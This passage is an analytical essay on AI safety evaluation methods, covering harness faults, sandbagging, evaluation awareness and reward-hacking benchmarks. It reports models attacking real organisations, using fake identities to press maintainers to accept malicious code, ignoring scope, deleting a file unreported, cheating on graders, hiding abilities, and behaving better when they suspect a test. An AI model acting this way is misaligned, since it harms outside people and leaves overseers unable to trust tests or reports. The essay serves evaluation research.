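Missing tools have a similar effect. UK AISI used to give models open internet access during its cyber tests so that they could download what they needed, as a capable human attacker would, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this access stopped being standard after models misused it in July 2026. The change was sensible, but a model that fails on a sealed network may have failed because it lacked a tool that any attacker can download. UK AISI is building finer network controls to keep some of the realism. Evaluators can also stock a sealed network with the usual tools beforehand.

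A refusal counts as a failure in most capability tests, so evaluators often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests or has had that training removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training), including helpful-only ones. Different snapshots did best in different fields, and for many dangerous abilities Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved. That score is probably partly due to luck, so it slightly overstates the model's ability. This makes a pass more convincing, because every snapshot had to score below the threshold.

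Refusals can also produce a pass in a disposition test, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and it matters most when a model may be underperforming on purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues found that auditors could not reliably identify models that were hiding abilities. Prompting was also an unreliable way to recover those abilities, but further training consistently restored the models' full performance, even with a single correct demonstration of the task.

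The training sometimes raised the scores of clean models as well, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. For a capability pass, the company doesn't need to know whether M was concealing its skill or the evaluators had written bad prompts. If M fools the audit software in 1 percent of attempts before training and 9 percent afterwards, 9 percent is the figure to compare with the limit.

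This method requires at least one correct demonstration. An accountant can supply a forged ledger that fools the software, but nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human knows how to carry out. The experiment also used models made for the purpose, and natural cases may differ.

### A task with its solution off limits

UK AISI's July 2026 tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing network with a new one. In ten of these runs, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI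 found no resulting harm.

XenoSpectrum's news article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of the prompts mistakenly prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 received such a prompt in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven of them.

In a capability test, this error makes a pass more likely, because a model that obeys the prompt can't retrieve the flag by the intended route, however skilled it is. Suppose an obedient model solves 60 percent of properly configured runs, and 10 of its 43 runs have the faulty prompt. It will solve about 46 percent overall, and evaluators who don't know about the error will underestimate its capability. A model with the same skills that ignores the restriction may score higher, so the error can also distort comparisons between models.

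In a test of disposition, the same error makes a model more likely to fail, because a model with no permitted way forward is under more pressure to break the rules. UK AISI sees good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks make models more transgressive. But the faulty harness can't be the whole explanation for the misconduct, because UK AISI also saw such behaviour in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

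Bad behaviour on an impossible task is still meaningful. The original ledger test uses such a task, since M can't honestly match a payment to an invoice that doesn't exist. Real customers will sometimes ask for the impossible too, and the company needs to know what M does then. A model that stays within the rules has passed a more severe test than if the task had an easy honest solution. The evaluators only need to know that the task is impossible and accept an honest report of the problem as a good result.

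UK AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. An accountant could run a check like this on the capability version of the ledger test by attempting the forgery in the simulation, with the same permissions and tools that M will have. If she can't finish, M's failure to finish is no evidence that it lacks the skill.

### A model told it was offline

Anthropic's environments had a different fault, a misconfiguration that left models connected to the internet. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew at the time that it did.

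In two of the first three incidents, the model also had trouble reaching its simulated target. Claude Opus 4.7 found and attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one. A model that can't reach the simulated target can't retrieve the flag from it, so the harness would record a failure. That failure would count as evidence of poor hacking ability, even if the model had broken into a real company during the run.

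The open connection could instead have raised a capability score, for example if a model had found useful tools or a published solution online, so its effect depends on what the model did with it.

When a test measures disposition, the false statement tends to make a bad result look worse than it is. A model that attacks a real company it believes is fictional has made a mistake but may not be reckless. Anthropic took roughly this view in July 2026, when it judged the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment.

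By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said it believed. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to the models and restarted them from various points in the transcripts. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

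These experiments separate the harness's effects from the model's, as Mayo recommends, by changing the suspect assumption and checking whether the behaviour changes too. A vague prompt seems to explain much of what Opus 4.7 did. The false statement about the internet explains less of what Mythos 5 did, since it carried on after the researchers had largely corrected the statement.

The reruns also weakened one apparently good result. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. When the researchers reran the model from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

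If the seal had worked, a pass would have been ambiguous, because a model that never leaves a sealed network may have respected the boundary or may have had no way across. The July review found three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it covered, or about one in 23,500. That rate measures how often Claude attacks real systems only if Claude could have reached one in every run and the review caught every attack.

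Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment of this severity. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### What to do about unintended solutions

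A model sometimes succeeds by a route the evaluators didn't intend, such as finding the test's answers online. Counting these successes inflates a capability score, but treating them all as failures can deflate it. Anthropic's correction to its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, shows the difference between these two ways of scoring. BrowseComp isn't a safety test, but safety evaluators face the same choice.

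A team of Opus 4.6 agents originally scored 86.81 percent. An improved method of detecting cheating then flagged 11 answers as unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The agents still got eight of the 11 right, so the score fell only to 86.57 percent. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, it would have fallen to about 85.9 percent. For a single agent, Anthropic marked the three flagged answers wrong without a rerun, and that score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

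These differences are tiny, but a release decision can depend on a few successes. Suppose M fools the audit software in 25 of 1,000 attempts, and 11 of those successes exploited a bug that exists only in the simulated version. If the evaluators discard those 11 successes, M scores 1.4 percent and passes. But exploiting the bug doesn't prove that M needed it to succeed. If the evaluators fix the bug and rerun the 11 attempts, and M succeeds in eight, it scores 2.2 percent and fails.

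If the bug behind a shortcut also exists in the software that real firms use, a fraudster could exploit it too, so the evaluators have no reason to exclude successes that relied on it.

### Reading the transcripts

A score doesn't record why a model failed, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out whether the model couldn't do the task or wouldn't do it, or whether something in the harness prevented it.

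| Explanation | What the reader finds | What the evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| M could not | It had what it needed, made a serious attempt and got it wrong | Count the failure, and try better prompts or further training |
| M would not | It declined, or made only a token effort | Rerun the task on a helpful-only version |
| The harness prevented it | A tool crashed, the target was unreachable, or M ran out of steps | Repair the fault and rerun |

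Suppose M makes 400 attempts to fool the audit software and succeeds in four, a rate of 1 percent, which counts as a pass. An accountant then reads the 396 failures. M refused in 160, ran out of steps in 100 and met a software error in 36. In the other 100, it completed a forgery and the software detected it. M therefore succeeded in four of the 104 attempts it finished, or 3.8 percent. The evaluators can no longer treat 1 percent as a measurement of what M can do, though 3.8 percent isn't a reliable estimate either, since M may have finished only the easier ledgers.

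The distinction is just as useful in tests of disposition. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says such tests are meant to find out whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity, and a run with a broken ledger tool gives M no opportunity. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly distinguished models that abandoned an attack because it was harmful or out of scope from models that were stopped by practical barriers. The second group might attack more often where attacking was easier.

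Transcripts can mislead a reader who accepts the model's own account. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that the automated monitors it designed to read a model's reasoning would have accepted this claim and missed the incident. A model hiding an ability might likewise leave a transcript that looks like an honest failure. Readers should therefore compare what a model wrote with what it did, and test their explanation for a failure where they can. If they think a broken tool stopped M, they can fix it and see whether M succeeds.

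Evaluators also have to find the right transcripts. Anthropic's July review used an AI agent to search for them and missed a set of runs that had internet access. The fourth incident came to light in August, after the company found those runs while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The company found no other case as serious. UK AISI discovered its own incident from unusual network traffic, which doesn't depend on a model's explanation of what it is doing.

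### How much effort is enough

Evaluators will never show that they have elicited everything M can do, but the company rarely needs to show this. It needs to know whether people who might use M for fraud could get more out of it than the evaluators did, which is Barnett and Thiergart's standard for misuse. UK AISI used the same standard when it opened internet access to match a capable human attacker. For M, the company might consider three kinds of fraudster.

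| Threat | What the evaluators should allow |
|---|---|
| A clerk with an ordinary subscription | The product as sold, a few days of writing prompts, and one or two attempts, because a detected forgery would bring in the auditor |
| A criminal group with its own copy of the audit software | Filters off, extra tools, expert help, and hundreds of attempts in private |
| Someone who has stolen M's weights, the numbers that make up the model | All of this, plus a helpful-only version and further training |

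How reassuring a score is depends on the threat. If M succeeds in 1 percent of independent attempts, a clerk who tries twice has about a 2 percent chance of getting a forgery past the software. A group that can try 300 times in private, and submit only a forgery that works, has about a 95 percent chance. A pass line of 2 percent per attempt therefore means little until the company decides how many attempts to assume the fraudster gets.

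Whether a refusal protects anyone also depends on who is using M. If the clerk can use M only through the company's product, M's refusal to help is part of what protects the clerk's employer, but it doesn't protect anyone from a thief who can train the refusal away. A company that relies on refusals should therefore say that it has tested the product's safeguards, not that M lacks the ability.

Once the evaluators have specified the threat, they can check whether more effort still raises M's success rate. If M succeeds in 0.8 percent of attempts with a day's work on prompts, 0.9 percent with two days and 0.9 percent with four, another week of the same work is unlikely to take it past 2 percent. If the figures are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 percent, the evaluators have stopped too soon. A flat result applies only to the kind of effort they increased, so they would still have to try further training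 before making a claim about stolen weights.

The answer can also go out of date, because fraudsters can use techniques and tools invented after the test. The company should repeat the evaluation when these improve. If a later test goes badly, it can restrict a product that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall stolen or published weights. A model whose weights could be stolen or published therefore needs to pass by a wider margin.

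Naming a threat helps least when the worry is that M will act on its own, because there is no fraudster whose budget the evaluators can match. They can still train M further and check their methods on models with hidden abilities, but they can't say how much effort would clearly be enough.

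## Whether the model recognised the test

M may also have passed because it inferred what the evaluators were testing. Every scenario in the ledger test contains a payment without an invoice, a deadline, and an auditor waiting for a summary. M's training data probably includes descriptions of many tests built this way, and M might report the missing invoice only because it predicts that someone will check.

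Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing its behaviour. Simulation awareness is the model's belief that its surroundings or tool results are not real. A model can have either without the other, and they tend to shift the test score in opposite directions.

### Too safe or too dangerous

Suppose the simulated auditor answers every email within two seconds. M might infer that somebody is checking its honesty and report a gap that it would have covered up in a real firm, which would make M look safer than it is. Or M might infer that the firm doesn't exist and that a forged invoice can't hurt anyone, and forge one that it would never have forged for a real customer, which would make M look more dangerous than it is. So if the assumption that M didn't suspect a test of its behaviour is false, the result is biased toward a pass, and if the assumption that M took the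 firm to be real is false, the result is usually biased toward a fail.

Evaluation awareness makes a forecast inaccurate only if M suspects a test more often during the evaluation than in real jobs. Suppose M forges invoices in 4 percent of the jobs where it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of the evaluators' runs, it will forge an invoice in 0.4 percent of them, which matches the four flags in 1,000 that the company saw. If it suspects a test in only 5 percent of real jobs, it will forge an invoice in 3.8 percent of them. But if it also suspected a test in 90 percent of real jobs, the rate there would be 0.4 percent, as the evaluation predicted.

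### UK AISI's hundred scenarios

After the July 2026 incident, in which some of the tasks were faulty, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread such behaviour was. Claude Opus 5, running in UK AISI's version of Petri, simulated the result of every command, so nothing the models did could reach the real internet. The instructions named the systems each model was allowed to attack. Each run began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, so the model started out stuck. The researchers switched off the developers' cyber filters and recorded how far each model went towards attacking someone outside the exercise. The final stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code to that outsider.

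| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
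| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The reasons come from the models' written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues call them only indicative, because many transcripts mixed several reasons and some were hard to interpret.

The harness could detect a badly behaved model, since it caught Mythos 5 misbehaving in most of its runs. It also found a difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, whose behaviour Anthropic had rated as roughly comparable after its own tests. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text in UK AISI's test, so its rate of 8 percent is probably too low, but the gap between the two models is still large.

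The prompt told all eight models that the exercise was a hacking competition. Evaluation awareness in this study therefore means only suspecting that the exercise was a test of alignment, that is, of whether the model respects its limits.

### Two different zeros

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outsider but never delivered one, mostly citing practical barriers as the reason. Its zero therefore partly reflects limited capability, and the score might be higher with an easier target or a more skilful successor. OpenAI's next two models scored 7 and 32 percent. Greater skill may not fully explain the increase, because when those models held back, they mostly said that the attack was out of scope or harmful.

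Opus 5.5 was the only model that never developed an attack. It mostly cited scope or harm, as a well-behaved model would, but a badly behaved model that recognised an alignment test might write the same thing. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers also reran the July incident in simulation, and Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. After reading its transcripts, they thought its greater suspicion might explain part of the improvement.

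In a hypothetical evaluation, a model makes no attacks in 300 runs, which gives a 95 percent upper limit of 1.0 percent on its attack rate. If it voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 240 of those runs, only the other 60 are evidence about what it does when it suspects nothing, and the limit for that situation is 4.9 percent. If those 60 runs were repeats of only 20 scenarios, the limit could be as high as 14 percent.

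The 60 runs without suspicion may also be an unusually easy sample. A model has most reason to suspect a test when a temptation looks planted, so in these runs it may never have noticed an outsider it could attack. Evaluators could check how many of the 60 runs reached the point where an attack was possible.

### Better training or more suspicion?

Anthropic published its own assessment of the July incident on the same day as UK AISI. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that "we cannot confidently attribute the decrease" to better alignment rather than to greater evaluation awareness. These positions are compatible, since Anthropic said only that training may have helped. Unlike UK AISI, Anthropic knows how it changed its training, but it also has more to gain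 from crediting that training.

Suspicion of a test could explain the whole improvement only if it were nearly universal. Suppose Mythos 5.1 is no better than Mythos 5, so that it attacks in 60 percent of the runs where it suspects nothing, and that it never attacks when it suspects a test. To score 0.3 percent, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5 percent of runs. If it suspected one in 80 percent of runs, it would still attack in 12 percent. If it sometimes attacked despite its suspicion, even 99.5 percent would not be enough. I therefore think training caused some of the improvement.

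There is also evidence that the 0.3 percent makes Mythos 5.1 look safer than it is. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the model still took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs in Anthropic's own simulated exercise. That is a little over a third of Mythos 5's rate there, whereas in UK AISI's exercises its rate was about a two-hundredth of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5.1 may have been more suspicious in UK AISI's test, but the exercises and their definitions of bad behaviour also differed, which could also explain the discrepancy. Still, anyone who had seen only the 0.3 percent would have badly underestimated how often Mythos 5.1 misbehaves in Anthropic's exercise.

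### When a model says that nothing is real

GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of its runs. The figure was 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 percent for each of the other models. The description was correct, because Opus 5 had generated all the results. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent attack rate may therefore be higher than it would be on a real network.

UK AISI had examined this problem a month earlier. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) thought simulation awareness might have driven some of the model's attacks, but they doubted it excused them. GPT-6 Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another. Some of its evidence was also false. It dismissed one string as synthetic for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the string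 did have 64.

They also ran a variant of the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, adding a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The added sentence gave the model no reason to think its surroundings were more real, so believing they were fake can't have been enough to make it attack. Uncertainty about the rules seems to have contributed a great deal to the attacks.

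Mythos 5's behaviour is a stronger reason to distrust such statements. In the July incident, it called the people it was attacking simulated when they were real. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the incident, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the targets were real people with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked directly, it usually said that this would harm a real person. It said increasingly often that the target was simulated as the attack went on. A second model, judging only the results from Mythos 5's tools, found evidence against any link between the target and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

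The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because Mythos 5's errors consistently favoured continuing with the task. If they are right, the model's belief that nothing is real may be a result of its decision to attack rather than a cause of it. Correcting the score for simulation awareness would then discount the behaviour the test was meant to detect.

Models also form this belief outside tests. OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the four incidents in which Claude had real internet access by mistake, the prompt had told it that it was in a simulation. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will therefore sometimes do so when its actions have real effects. UK AISI recommends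 that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, although the 32 percent figure doesn't predict what GPT-6 Astra would do on a real network.

### Attempts to separate the causes

The obvious remedy is a more convincing test. The model that ran Souly and colleagues' simulation tended to get some details wrong, such as the long strings of characters that identify files, so they gave it tools for these. They also told it to watch for signs that the tested model had spotted a mistake, and gave it more turns to correct the mistake. An earlier version of the test, which supplied results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, lacked these improvements. Even with these improvements, GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fabricated in 89 percent of runs in the October study. Realism helped more in UK AISI's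 earlier work on Claude models. *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that a more realistic scaffold, meaning the software through which a model works, reduced how often models considered that they were being tested.

Realism can also make a test less safe. A real network is the most convincing, but a model on a real network can attack real people, as Mythos 5 did in July. To test M, the company could copy a real firm's books into the simulation with the firm's permission, but it shouldn't let M email a real auditor to see whether M lies.

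Evaluators can also take their prompts from real use, as OpenAI does when it replays old conversations through a new model. UK AISI has compared its test runs with tasks from its own use of Claude Code. Real tasks contain no planted temptation that could reveal the test, but most therefore contain no temptation at all. If a payment lacks an invoice in one real job out of 500, the company needs 500,000 old jobs to get the 1,000 opportunities for forgery that the ledger test provides. It could instead remove an invoice from each of 1,000 real jobs, but then M might notice the change.

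An easier method is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether it behaves differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task on which Claude models tended to cheat and added one line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

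The result comes from a single environment, and peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. But it measures how much the idea of a test changes behaviour, which the transcript counts do not. The change was large for Fable 5.2 but small for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's scores on that task would need little correction even if it had suspected a test throughout.

The 34 percent may understate how often the model cheats when it doesn't suspect a test, because it could have suspected one even without the added line. If it did so in half of those runs, and cheated in them at the same 7 percent rate as when it was told, it must have cheated in 61 percent of the other half to average 34. That is slightly above Fable 5.1's 57 percent, so on these assumptions the newer model would be better at noticing that it was being watched but no more honest on this task than the older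 one. The figure of one half is invented, and evaluators would have to measure the real share.

A model may also take the added line as a hint about what the user wants and obey it, as it would obey a request to be careful. A comparison line, such as one stating that the work will go straight to a customer, would help to distinguish this side effect from the intended effect. If cheating falls just as far with the comparison line, then M or Fable is responding to any reminder that its work matters.

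Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition of a test. They find a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model is in a test, weaken it, and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. In the same year, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in deployment. After they altered its internal activity, it wrote in the deployment style even when the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested.

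This method can damage more than the model's recognition of the test. The thoughts "someone is testing me" and "something is wrong here" may involve overlapping internal activity, and a bookkeeper needs the second thought to notice fraud. If M forges more invoices after the change, the researchers may have removed its suspicion of the evaluators, or they may have made it careless. They can check by making random changes of the same strength to its internal activity, and by testing whether it still keeps ordinary accounts correctly. If the random changes produce as many forgeries, the original result is not evidence about evaluation awareness.

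### Suspicion that the transcript doesn't show

A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and counts of suspicious transcripts miss those cases. In the invented case with 300 runs, suppose the model had silently suspected a test in 20 of the 60 runs that looked free of suspicion. The upper limit for the remaining 40 would be 7.2 percent.

One way to look for such cases is to ask the model afterwards. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers said the purpose was at least partly to test alignment. It had raised the idea unprompted in 2 percent of runs. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, since the question may have suggested the idea. Suspicion is easy to miss even when the model writes it down. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes overlooked GPT-6 Astra's statements about simulation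 when analysing whole transcripts, because its reasoning differed so much from earlier models'. They had to check each message separately.

Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. Awareness also seems to be growing. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, and that Mythos Preview appeared more aware than Opus 4.6.

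For its latest models, Anthropic has tried to count only test awareness that affected the model's behaviour. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model privately treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 percent and Opus 5 in 32 percent.

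These figures answer part of the objection, and they are high enough to be worrying. They can't be used in the calculation about UK AISI's exercises, because a model may recognise one set of tests more easily than another. If the 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 did apply there, a model that behaved like Mythos 5 would still have attacked in about 39 percent of runs. The figures also depend on a judge, which makes errors like any other grader. Anthropic could estimate its error rates by training a model to recognise a certain test without mentioning it, then checking how often the judge detects this.

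Experiments like peralice's don't depend on reading a model's thoughts. If M behaves differently when the evaluators add or remove a clue, the clue mattered, whether or not M mentioned it. The experiment is less useful when M's behaviour stays the same, because M may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Only a comparison with real work can distinguish these, and the company has to read enough of that work to find the rare failures.

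Mythos Preview shows why that comparison is worth making. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely inside the company, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the most concerning behaviours emerged only in the monitored internal use that followed. The model may have behaved better during the review because it recognised the test. But a day is also too short to test long tasks, so the review could have missed these behaviours even if the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

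### The December ranking

In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This was based on a report from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that had just launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, or getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the job. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

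GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and the seven best models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If 25 scenarios and five repeats mean 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent is a single run. The upper limit on its rate is then about 3.7 percent, and could be higher if the runs weren't independent. Chance can't explain the gap between that and Gemini's 62.8 percent. A grader that misses all cheating can't explain it either, since the grader caught Gemini in most runs. But Gemini's score shows only that the harness detects cheating during the test, not that it would detect a model that cheats in real use and stops when it recognises a benchmark.

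This matters most for Fable 5.2, because peralice found that one line about a benchmark cut its cheating on one task by about four fifths. On a separate set of honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberately tempting shortcut, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. Gray Swan's test gave the two models the same score. But Fable 5.2 exploited an accidental flaw in the scoring of a standard programming task, and peralice tentatively concluded that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, Fable 5.2, the newer model, has learned to avoid shortcuts that look planted, and a benchmark made of planted shortcuts will overstate its honesty.

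Gray Swan could test this explanation without redesigning the benchmark. It could run each scenario with and without a line saying that it is a test, and add some tasks with flaws that nobody planted. If GPT-6.2 Astra stayed near 0.8 percent on those tasks too, the ranking would be much better evidence of how it behaves at work. If its rate rose to 20 percent, customers would learn that the published score did not reflect how the model behaves on tasks without planted flaws.
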